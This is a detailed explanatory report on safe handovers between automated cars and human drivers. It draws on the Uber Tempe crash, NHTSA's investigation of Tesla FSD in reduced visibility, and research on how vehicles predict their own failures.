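# Judging the Car and Judging the Driver: The Two Estimates Behind a Safe Handover of Control

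## What a handover of control requires

A car that can drive itself only under some conditions will eventually meet a situation it can't handle, such as fog, the end of a motorway or a sensor failure. Unless the car can then end the trip safely on its own, a person has to drive. The transfer of control from the vehicle to the driver is called a handover, and the driver's part in it is the takeover. A safe handover depends on two estimates, one of automation fitness (the vehicle's ability to drive safely now and in the near future) and one of driver readiness (the driver's ability to resume driving safely within the time available).

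Fitness and readiness were both missing when a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she was crossing. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, delayed braking for one second by design, and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. The safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and step in,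 had a television show streaming on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact, looked up with about 1 second left, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit.

### Who has to notice the limit

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, publishes the usual vocabulary for dividing the work between car and driver. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive wherever a competent person could). Handovers mostly concern Levels 2 and 3, and Level 4 is useful for contrast.

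At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road throughout. The system cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver must notice when it has reached its limit and act at once. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), a technical specification on driver readiness at Level 2, places this duty on the driver whether or not the system gives an alert, and makes no exception for systems that allow hands-free driving. It also acknowledges that supervision involves vigilance, which people are bad at sustaining. SWOV's *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute, says that staying focused on traffic without driving can be very tiring.

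At Level 3 the car drives and watches the road under set conditions, and the driver may look away. The car's software has to determine whether the car is about to leave those conditions or the system has failed, and issue a takeover request in time (UN rules call it a transition demand). The driver only has to be receptive to the request. The 2018 edition of SAE International's taxonomy uses a fire alarm to explain how being receptive differs from monitoring, since a person can become aware of a ringing alarm without having monitored it. However, if a suspension part breaks and the car pulls hard to one side, the driver should react without waiting for a request.

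At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures and any departure from the conditions it is designed for. If the motorway ends and the person in the driver's seat is asleep, the car brings itself to a safe stop. It may invite that person to drive on, but safety does not depend on the response. Since Level 4 needs no driver as a fallback, only the first estimate, that of the car, is still needed. SAE International accordingly describes monitoring of the user as useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3.

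The levels describe the role that the design assigns to each party, not how well either performs it. The NTSB put the Uber car's intended level at 4, for example, but during testing the operator had essentially the same job as a Level 2 driver. Uber required her to monitor the road, hover her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and intervene in an emergency.

The "set conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD). It covers the roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic for which the designers built the system. An ODD can be as narrow as low-speed traffic on a motorway in fair weather with good lane markings, or a single military base in daylight at no more than 25 mph. Uber's ODD in Tempe covered mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software would not start away from a mapped route, but Uber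 left it to the operators to follow the weather limits.

A system can be inside its ODD and still be unfit to drive, as happened in Tempe. The road was dry, Uber permitted night driving, its fleet had covered that route about 50,000 times, and the system reported no sensor or software failure on the trip. But the software had no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk. An ODD check catches only the limits that the designers wrote down, and they had not written down this one.

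### From the request to stable control

A Level 3 handover begins when the car predicts that it will reach a limit. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), a technical report on designing handover experiments, lists the triggers as a system failure, an object or event that the system cannot handle, and an exit from the ODD. These allow very different amounts of warning. A map shows the end of a motorway well in advance, whereas a radar can fail without notice. Uber's system alerted the operator early when the car was about to leave the mapped area, but only at the moment of disengagement when a sensor failed.

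The system then issues a request for the driver to take over. A Level 2 system may shut off immediately afterward, but a Level 3 system keeps driving for "at least several seconds," in SAE International's 2018 wording. In one of SAE's examples, a car with a failed radar slows down while it waits for the driver.

The driver then has to look back at the road and take hold of the wheel, and may first need to put a laptop somewhere safe, take off glasses or sit up from a reclined seat. Hands on the wheel are an unreliable sign that the driver is back in control. ISO cites a 2016 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues in which reading the news or watching a video did not affect how quickly drivers grasped the wheel after a request, which they did almost by reflex. But it made their steering afterwards significantly worse.

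Putting hands on the wheel does not give the driver an understanding of the scene. Suppose a stationary obstacle blocks the lane and another car is travelling alongside. The driver has to judge the gap and the relative speed before deciding whether to pull out ahead of that car or behind it. A driver who has been reading has not seen the situation develop.

The last stage is stable control. In other experiments that ISO reviews, drivers who had been doing a task that occupied their eyes and hands swerved abruptly around the obstacle and then held the new lane unsteadily. Drivers with a purely mental task steered late and passed closer to the obstacle. Measuring takeover time only until the hands touch the wheel would leave out these steering problems, and studies differ on where they end the measurement.

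If nobody takes over, the car should perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop. SAE International's definition of Level 3 relies on the driver to respond and does not guarantee this manoeuvre, though a Level 3 car may stop in its lane with the hazard lamps on as a back-up if the driver ignores the request.

### Time left against time needed

All of these stages have to fit into the time the car has left. Let *B* be the time budget, the time between the takeover request and the moment when the vehicle can no longer drive safely. Let *D* be the takeover time of this particular driver in their present state, and *m* a safety margin. The handover is safe if

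*B* > *D* + *m*.

Nobody knows either time when the request goes out. *B* is a forecast about the road, the weather and the software, and *D* is a forecast about the driver. The designer therefore has to decide how close to 1 the probability P(*B* > *D*) must be. The European research project MEDIATOR later built a prototype around this kind of comparison.

The probability that a driver takes over in time can be poor even when the average time budget comfortably exceeds the average takeover time. In an invented example, the budget averages 10 seconds and the takeover time 6, and the two vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The driver has 4 seconds to spare on average, but the difference between the two times has a standard deviation of about 2.8 seconds, so the budget runs out before the driver is done in roughly 8 handovers out of 100.

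The Tempe crash provides real figures, though only for one operator. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and she took manual control 3 seconds later. The alert before the crash came only 0.2 seconds before impact. Even if the system had alerted her as soon as the software registered an emergency, she would have had only 1.2 seconds. To give her 3 seconds, it would have had to alert her while it was still switching between classifying the object as "vehicle" and "other" and predicting that it would stay out of the car's path. Even then, she would have had no time left to brake. An operator watching the road would not have needed an alert, and the NTSB calculated that she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond.

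The obvious remedy is to ask the driver to take over earlier, but the less certain a limit is when the request goes out, the more requests will prove needless. Uber used its one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Frequent disengagements also erode trust. ISO observes that this distrust might improve takeovers, since a wary driver pays attention, but that it may also lead people to stop using the system. Designers can also shorten the time a takeover needs by keeping the driver ready to respond.

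### Fit or unfit, ready or not

If the car is either fit or unfit and the driver is either ready or not, there are four combinations, each of which requires a different action.

| | Driver ready | Driver not ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Car fit** | The car may go on driving; the driver may take over at will. | The car keeps control and does not hand over. It tries to restore the driver's readiness before it needs it. |
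| **Car unfit, or soon to be** | The car issues a takeover request and hands over. | The car rouses the driver if time allows; otherwise it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. |

A car that is fit to drive may still have to give control to an unready driver. SAE International expects a Level 3 car to yield when the driver asks, even if the driver is half asleep, because the driver may have felt a broken suspension component that the automation does not monitor. In that case the car is less fit than its software indicates. A Level 4 car may instead delay giving up control in a tight curve until the driver's steering shows full engagement, or keep control until it has left a convoy with gaps too small for a human driver. At Level 2, a fit car with an unready driver barely exists as a case, because the car is fit only while somebody supervises it. An inattentive driver is already a safety problem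 there, and the system has to get that driver's attention back.

When the car is unfit and the driver is unready, safety depends on what the car can still do. Even a minimal risk manoeuvre requires it to stop without hitting anything. Uber's car had very little backup for this case. Its software would not brake hard if that could only reduce the severity of a collision, not prevent it, and the company had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the results probably overstate the system's performance. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash on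 a closed course with a dummy, and the NTSB reports that the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before striking it. A fairly simple braking system that depended on neither Uber's software nor the operator would have helped a great deal here.

Using the table also requires knowing which combination applies, but the car has only estimates, and each can be wrong in two directions. If the software rates an unfit car as fit, it sends no takeover request, and if it rates a fit car as unfit, it sends a needless one. A driver monitoring system, meaning cameras or other sensors with software that infers attention or tiredness, may mistake a ready driver for an unready one and stop the car in live traffic for no reason. Jan Souman, a human factors scientist at the Dutch research organisation TNO, is concerned about the opposite mistake. In TNO's *Safe co-drivership with AVs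 requires advanced Human-Vehicle Interaction and Driver Monitoring Systems* (2024), he asks what happens if the system wrongly judges the driver to be awake and transfers control in what is most likely a critical situation. Drowsiness detection was first used to help people who were already driving, but when a handover depends on it, its errors can affect whether the car or the driver is in control.

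### Why there are two estimates

No single instrument measures whether the next minute will be safe, because the two estimates measure different things. Automation fitness concerns the road ahead and the car's own hardware and software, while driver readiness concerns a human being. The SAE International taxonomy separates monitoring the user from monitoring the driving environment, the vehicle and the automation's own performance. The last three all contribute to the estimate of automation fitness.

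Judging the car and judging the driver require different sensors. Uber's car carried a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras to observe its surroundings. The camera facing the operator was part of a separate fleet-monitoring device. It recorded her looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight, but nothing in the car acted on this. Supervisors could review such recordings afterwards but rarely did.

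The deeper difference is in ground truth, the correct answer against which engineers check an estimate. For the car, it is often available after the event. The object on Mill Avenue was a pedestrian, and anyone who replays the sensor data can see when the software had it wrong. Ground truth for a driver is far harder to get. As Souman says, we can't look inside someone's head, so researchers infer awareness from behaviour such as eye movement, and he expects that some uncertainty will always remain. ISO's list of measures supports his view. For drowsiness, it includes blink duration, electrical recordings of the brain and a scale on which people rate their own sleepiness. For mind wandering, some studies interrupt drivers and ask whether their minds were wandering at that moment. Situation awareness, the driver's grasp of what is around the car and what it will do next, is hard to measure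 precisely and continuously without disturbing the driver.

Some unreadiness is barely visible. A driver may sit upright with open eyes but be unprepared to respond because they believe the car is monitoring the road, when it has dropped to a level of automation at which it doesn't. SWOV calls this mistaken belief mode confusion.

Readiness also depends on what the driver has to be ready for. The Uber operator responded to an announced handover in 3 seconds, but 19 minutes later she missed an unannounced hazard. Her first response would have passed a test of receptivity, which is the Level 3 standard. But her task required her to watch continuously, and she failed to do that for much of the trip.

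### When both errors have the same cause

The errors in the two estimates are independent only if nothing makes both more likely at the same time. The use of different sensors to judge different objects might suggest independence, but does not guarantee it. If the errors are independent, the chance of both estimates failing at once is the product of two small numbers, and so very small.

Night driving on a dull road could well do so. ISO notes that long drives and monotonous surroundings tend to make drivers drowsy faster, and TNO names difficult light as a problem for driver monitors. This example assumes that darkness also makes the car more likely to miss a hazard.

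The following numbers are invented. Out of 10 million minutes of automated driving, 9 million are by day and 1 million are on monotonous roads at night. By day, the car overlooks a limit in 1 minute out of 1,000, and the monitor mistakes an unready driver for a ready one equally often. At night, each error happens in 1 minute out of 100. The two errors are independent within the day and within the night.

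Each error then occurs in 19,000 of the 10 million minutes, a rate of 1.9 per 1,000. Both errors occur together in 9 minutes by day (9 million divided by a million) and 100 by night (1 million divided by 10,000), for a total of 109. That is about three times the 36 minutes or so that someone would expect from multiplying the overall rate by itself.

In general, the probability that the car and the monitor both err equals the product of their average error rates plus the covariance of the two rates across conditions, which measures how far they rise and fall together. So even carefully measured overall error rates for the car and the monitor are not enough to work out how often both fail. Finding that out requires the rates for each condition, or tests of both systems together in the conditions that are bad for both.

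The car can also affect the driver more directly. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so operators are more likely to become complacent as automation improves. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times with the automation in control. An engineer who halves the car's error rate therefore cannot assume that the driver will be as ready to take over as before.

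## Tesla's camera system in glare, fog and dust

Uber's sensors detected the pedestrian in Tempe well before the crash, but the software misidentified what they had detected. In a series of Tesla crashes, the cameras did not have a clear view of the road in the first place. The cars were running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which despite its name is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road at all times. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that oversees vehicle recalls, is investigating whether the software fails to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver in time.

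### From four crashes to nine

A standing order requires carmakers to report to NHTSA certain crashes involving driver assistance. Four of Tesla's reports described cars that crashed with FSD engaged after entering an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one of these cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million cars on 17 October 2024.

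On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Just Auto says is required before the agency can pursue a recall. By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, still with one death, and the case covered about 3.2 million cars. The agency was also looking at six more recent crashes that might be related.

NHTSA also changed its description of the problem. In 2024 it described a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By 2026 it suspected a failure of FSD's degradation detection, the software that should recognise when the car's sensors have become unreliable.

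NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, contains the main findings. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings with the same failures. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA says the data "raise concerns", which is not a formal finding that the cars are defective.

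### Why Tesla added degradation detection

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with a forward-facing radar. In mid-2021 the company began moving to cameras alone. As part of that change, it developed degradation detection and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. NHTSA does not give Tesla's reasons, but the loss of radar probably made the feature necessary. Radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves, which fog, dust and low sun affect far less than they affect a camera, so a car with radar still has some information about the vehicle ahead when the camera image washes out. Without that backup, the car needs to detect when its camera images are unreliable.

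Tesla's engineers reportedly tried to talk Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, out of removing the radar, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). In messages to Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, Musk argued that cameras had become so good that ordinary radar added more noise than signal, and that cameras alone would be safer. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better still but said no such radar existed at the time, which Lambert, a persistent critic of FSD, disputed.

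Musk's argument has some merit for driving. When two sensors disagree, the software has to choose which one to use, and a radar that falsely detects an obstacle can make the car brake for nothing. But the disagreement is useful for detecting degradation. If the radar detects a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty lane, one of them is wrong, and that is a reason to slow down and alert the driver even before the faulty sensor is identified. So a radar too noisy to drive by might still have been worth keeping as a check on the cameras, provided it did not trigger alerts constantly.

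Tesla may have studied this. During the preliminary evaluation, it gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has since demanded the test records and correspondence behind it. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar detects things cameras miss. That may well be right, but the contents are not public, so the inference rests on the title.

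### Checking a camera with its own images

In the crashes where FSD missed the vehicle ahead, the cameras did not give the software a usable view of that vehicle, and the software detected the loss too late or not at all. Poor visibility alone need not cause a crash, because a car that detects that it can see only 30 metres can slow down and ask the driver to take over. If the car doesn't detect the problem, it will continue at full speed, because its estimate of its automation fitness has not fallen along with its actual fitness.

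The software uses the same images to find vehicles and to judge whether the images are clear enough, so failures at the two tasks are linked. Some obstructions are easy to detect. Mud on a lens makes a dark patch that stays still while the scene moves, and low sun can turn part of the image pure white. Fog and dust are harder to detect because they reduce contrast gradually, and a grey area without edges could be fog or plain road under a dull sky. If dust completely hides a vehicle, the image looks much as it would if no vehicle were there.

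It is still possible to detect poor visibility with cameras. Human drivers have only their eyes, and they can usually tell that it is foggy because they can't see the trees and lane markings they would expect to see at 100 metres. Software can learn similar cues, and there are general methods for predicting a vehicle's failures. Tesla appears to use a trained classifier. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), its letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training data for two versions of the detector, which Tesla calls the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks which kinds of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise. That may be the hardest question in the letter, because Tesla can list only the blind spots its engineers have found, a weakness that Uber's written limits shared.

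The driver is supposed to make up for all this. That is reasonable in thick fog, which the driver can see too, but the driver's view can differ from the cameras'. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes condensation forming between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover, which the system sometimes fails to detect. The driver then has a clear view of the road and no reason to suspect that FSD doesn't. Electrek gives no figures for how often this happens.

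NHTSA suggests in its July letter that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was in conditions it couldn't handle, or may not have known that it was their job to step in. A better detector would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second, a misunderstanding of what Level 2 means. The agency therefore asked Tesla whether each of 15 public statements implies more capability than the system has. One is Tesla's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Another is Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", a reply to a post with a video about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, had already raised concerns in 2025 about promoting FSD to drowsy drivers.

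### Where the warning time goes

The July letter contains 24 numbered requests. In the seventh, NHTSA breaks a warning into intervals and asks Tesla how long each one lasts, for every condition in which FSD hands control back:

1. from the moment an obstruction first comes into view until the system recognises it;
2. from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged;
3. from recognition until the system alerts the driver;
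4. from the alert until the system disengages.

The decision time and the alert time are both measured from recognition, so they overlap and should not be added together. The system could alert the driver before it has decided whether to disengage.

Let *T* be the time from the obstruction's first appearance to the last moment at which the car can still avoid a crash. Let *r* be the time the system takes to recognise the obstruction, and *a* the further time until it alerts the driver. The driver's time budget is what remains:

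*B* = *T* − *r* − *a*.

*B* still has to exceed takeover time plus a margin, *D* + *m*, so *T* has to be longer than *r* + *a* + *D* + *m*. Each second the system takes to recognize the problem leaves the driver one second less. Takeover time is measured from the alert, so it doesn't include this loss. The driver may look slow even though most of the time had passed before the alert appeared.

In an invented example, a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (about 56 mph) when a dust cloud comes into view. A stopped vehicle is hidden in the cloud 200 metres ahead, or 8 seconds away at that speed. The system alerts the driver 1 second after recognising the dust, and the driver, who is relying on the alert, brakes 3 seconds later. The brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs about 52 metres to stop. Only the time the system takes to recognise the dust varies.

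| Time to recognise the dust | Distance left when braking starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 75 metres | Stops 23 metres short |
| 2 seconds | 50 metres | Hits at about 11 mph |
| 3 seconds | 25 metres | Hits at about 40 mph |
| 4 seconds | None | Hits at 56 mph without braking |

The driver responds equally fast in all four cases. If recognition takes two seconds longer, a safe stop becomes a crash at 40 mph, because braking takes off the most speed in the last metres. NHTSA found that some alerts came "immediately before the crash", which corresponds to the bottom row or worse.

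NHTSA also asks what the car does with its own brakes and steering at or before disengagement, which could matter more than the alert. Suppose the system takes 3 seconds to recognise the dust, then immediately starts slowing the car gently, by 2 metres per second every second. By the time the driver brakes, the car is down to 17 metres per second with 41 metres left. It needs 24 metres to stop, so it avoids the 40 mph crash. To start slowing down, the system only has to detect that its view is blocked, not identify what is in the dust.

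It is not obvious how long FSD should stay engaged after it alerts the driver. If it disengages immediately, nobody may be controlling the car for the next few seconds, but if it stays engaged, a system with impaired vision keeps driving. Staying engaged while slowing down seems better in most cases, though a car that slows sharply in fog may be hit from behind.

The driver also needs time to notice the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Without the chime, a driver has to be looking at the screen to notice the alert. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on drivers. Tesla has not given a reason publicly, though it could have a good one, such as drivers learning to ignore an alarm that sounded too often.

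A more sensitive detector would recognise fog sooner but raise more false alarms. In its July letter, NHTSA therefore asks Tesla about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in reduced visibility, and about any trade-offs Tesla observed, such as a change in the number of real cases missed. On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into needless braking that covered 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). If needless braking is a minor hazard, Tesla could accept more of it to make the detector more sensitive. But that investigation began in 2022, and its result may not apply to a detector that triggers much more often.

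### Tesla's updates

Tesla has changed the system since the first crashes. It reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time.

That claim is modest, because an earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it, and Tesla apparently expects no difference in the other six crashes. In the summary that opened its engineering analysis, NHTSA expresses concern about the updated system as well as the original. In March 2026, the agency also did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

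On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that it had developed "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software works from the sensor's raw light readings rather than from a finished picture, in which very bright areas can lose their detail. If so, it could plausibly help a great deal when a car drives into low sun. It would help less in fog and dust, which scatter or block the light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA wants the test results, a list of the cars whose hardware can use the feature, and Tesla's assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

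The agency also asks whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds of its degradation detector because of photon counting. If the cameras work better in glare, it makes sense to let the detector tolerate more of it. But if Tesla has overestimated the improvement, the detector will miss some cases where the cameras still can't see, so an upgrade to the cameras can make the car's estimate of its own fitness to drive less accurate.

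In November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD, which it says controls speed more naturally in poor conditions, according to the Chinese outlet 纯电星球News (2026) in *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍*. Better speed control could give the driver more time, as in the dust example, but only in conditions that the software detects.

### Gaps in the crash data

Nobody outside Tesla can turn the nine crashes among 3.2 million cars into a rate, because that requires knowing how far the cars drove with FSD engaged in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help but wouldn't show the weather. Crash reports also leave out the times the detector worked and the driver took over. To find out how often the detector works, NHTSA needs the counts of correct alerts, false alerts and missed cases that it requested for both versions.

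The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, also cites numerous Tesla reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. Senator Markey's office noted in June 2026 that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits data to Tesla, so the automatic reporting system may receive nothing about some of the worst cases.

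Much of what Tesla has told the regulator is secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), which accompanied data on eight crashes, Tesla argues that publication would reveal how its software works and help competitors. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) concerns an earlier reply that has no public version. A carmaker has a fair interest in protecting its software, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the claim about three of the nine crashes or seeing how many seconds of warning any of the drivers had.

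Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes. The answer about warning intervals was still due in August. As of 5 December 2026, no reply was public, and Tesla had not recalled any cars over this problem. Its August recall of nearly 3 million vehicles was for doors that may be hard to open after a crash (Sinkewicz, *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors*, 2026). According to Electrek, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027.

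## Methods by which a vehicle predicts its own failure

Tesla built its degradation detection to detect when a camera has a poor view. But a car can also fail while its sensors are working, as in the Tempe crash, so an estimate of automation fitness has to cover more than the sensors. Engineers have four main ways to estimate fitness. The car can compare its surroundings with a written operational design domain (ODD). It can check its own parts and narrow the ODD when one of them degrades. It can measure how uncertain its neural networks are, or how unfamiliar their input is. And it can run a second model trained on past failures. These methods use different information, so a car can usefully combine them.

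### Checking the road against a written ODD

An ODD usually begins as a description in ordinary language, which software cannot check. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, turns such a description into statements that are either true or false at a given time and place. In the paper's example, a system may drive only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. Shakeri defines an attribute for each condition and lists the values it can take. The road type can be motorway, regional or rural, a pedestrian can be present or absent, and the speed can be any number. Each statement compares an attribute with a permitted value, as in "road type = motorway". The car measures the attributes and evaluates the statements, and it is inside its ODD while all of them are true.

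Because the statements refer to a time and a place, software can also evaluate them for a point further along the route. If the map shows that the motorway ends in 2.5 km and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the road-type statement will become false in three minutes, which is ample time for a handover and far more than the other methods can usually give.

Even a three-line ODD is easy to mistranslate. In words, Shakeri's example requires a road where pedestrians are prohibited, but the formal version requires that no pedestrian is present. A map can confirm the prohibition, but the car needs sensors to confirm that nobody is there, and if they miss someone, the software will wrongly classify the car as inside its ODD. The speed condition also changed, from "up to" 60 km/h to strictly below 60. Shakeri deliberately simplified the example and the speed error is harmless, but a real ODD has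 many more conditions that could be mistranslated.

An ODD check covers only the conditions that the designers listed and the car can measure. It works well for road type, location, speed and time of day, but less well for "heavy rain" or "good lane markings", because the designers have to decide which sensor readings count as heavy or good. If the car has no reading, they also have to decide whether to treat the condition as met. Treating it as unmet is safer but causes more needless takeover requests.

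### Narrowing the ODD when a part degrades

A written operational design domain (ODD) assumes that the car works as designed. If a radar fails or dirt covers a lens, the car can no longer handle all the conditions the ODD lists, though it may still handle some. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a design for this situation by Colwell and colleagues, called the restricted operational domain. One set of programs monitors the health of the car's parts, and a manager program tightens the ODD's limits when a part degrades. Another program checks whether the car is within the tightened limits, and a supervisor selects the response, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

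An invented example shows how a sensor fault can lower a car's safe speed. The car takes half a second to start braking and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. If its sensors can detect a stopped vehicle 60 metres ahead, it can drive at up to 24 metres per second (about 54 mph) and still stop in time. If dirt cuts the range to 30 metres, the highest safe speed drops to about 16 metres per second (36 mph), and the manager program would lower the permitted speed to match. On a motorway where 36 mph is dangerously slow, the car could no longer drive itself safely and would have to hand over control or stop.

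Judging how much a fault matters is the difficult part. Simple monitors only report whether a component works. Nolte and colleagues favour a graph of the car's capabilities, in which each capability has a quality score that depends on the capabilities beneath it. If the camera image loses contrast, for example, the score for finding lane markings falls, which lowers the score for staying in the lane, while the score for following the car ahead by radar hardly changes. The car could then keep following but stop changing lanes. Nolte and colleagues add that such decisions can take seconds, so the car may also need a separate backup layer that reacts to critical faults much faster.

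Component monitoring can catch a dead radar, a blocked lens or two sensors that disagree. It misses failures, possibly very common, in which every part works but the software makes a bad decision. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analyses simulated crashes by DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner (a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path). The planner had detected the other road user before 95.9% of the crashes. For a second planner, SparseDrive, the figure was 95.8%. The simulator stages dangerous encounters with other road users, so these figures are weak evidence about fog or glare. But in encounters like these, a monitor that only checked whether the car could detect other road users would have missed nearly every crash.

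### Uncertainty and unfamiliar input

A neural network produces an answer for any input, including one unlike anything in its training data. Researchers have several ways to estimate whether to trust that answer. They can use the network's confidence score, or run the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measure how much the answers vary, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. They can also measure how much the input differs from the training data.

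A common score for such measures is the AUROC, the probability that a measure rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1.

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built SelfOracle, an early detector of unfamiliar input. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. They trained the autoencoder on images from normal driving, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. They then fitted a probability distribution to its errors in normal driving and used it to set the alarm threshold for a chosen rate of false alarms.

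SelfOracle, a system that predicts when a driving network will fail, was tested in 72 runs of Udacity's driving simulator, with added darkness, rain or snow that the networks had not seen in training. A failure meant a collision or leaving the road. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the failures, up to 6 seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

That is a good result, but the test suited SelfOracle because the researchers caused the failures by making the scene unfamiliar. SelfOracle also has no information about the driving network itself. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) points out that the two share only their training data. If engineers trained a much worse driving network on the same images, SelfOracle would give the same warnings for a given scene.

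Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, retested SelfOracle in scenarios where the danger came from traffic. They ran Baidu's Apollo driving software in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, other cars cut in on a highway, and in the other, they crossed the car's path at an intersection without a protected turn. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms and three warnings in a row required, SelfOracle caught about 29% of the highway collisions and 68% of those at the intersection. It probably missed so many of the highway collisions because it detects unusual images, and a car cutting in looks much like any other car on a highway.

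Unfamiliarity predicted failure even less well in an audit of VAD, another end-to-end planner. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, measured how unusual VAD's internal representations of the scene were compared with those from its training data. These measures predicted bad plans with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53, little or no better than chance. The same approach reached 0.73 on a network that maps the lanes around the car. Unfamiliarity may therefore predict errors in perceiving the road better than errors in planning, though two networks are weak evidence for a general rule.

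Measuring variation in the network's answers has a different weakness, which is that the variation doesn't show whether the chosen path will hit anything. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied Monte Carlo dropout to a planner called UniAD and used the spread of its planned paths to predict collisions. The AUROC was 0.64 on recorded drives and 0.50, no better than chance, in simulation. The spread shows how many different paths the planner might choose. It can be wide at an open junction where several paths are safe, and it is zero when the planner consistently picks the same bad path.

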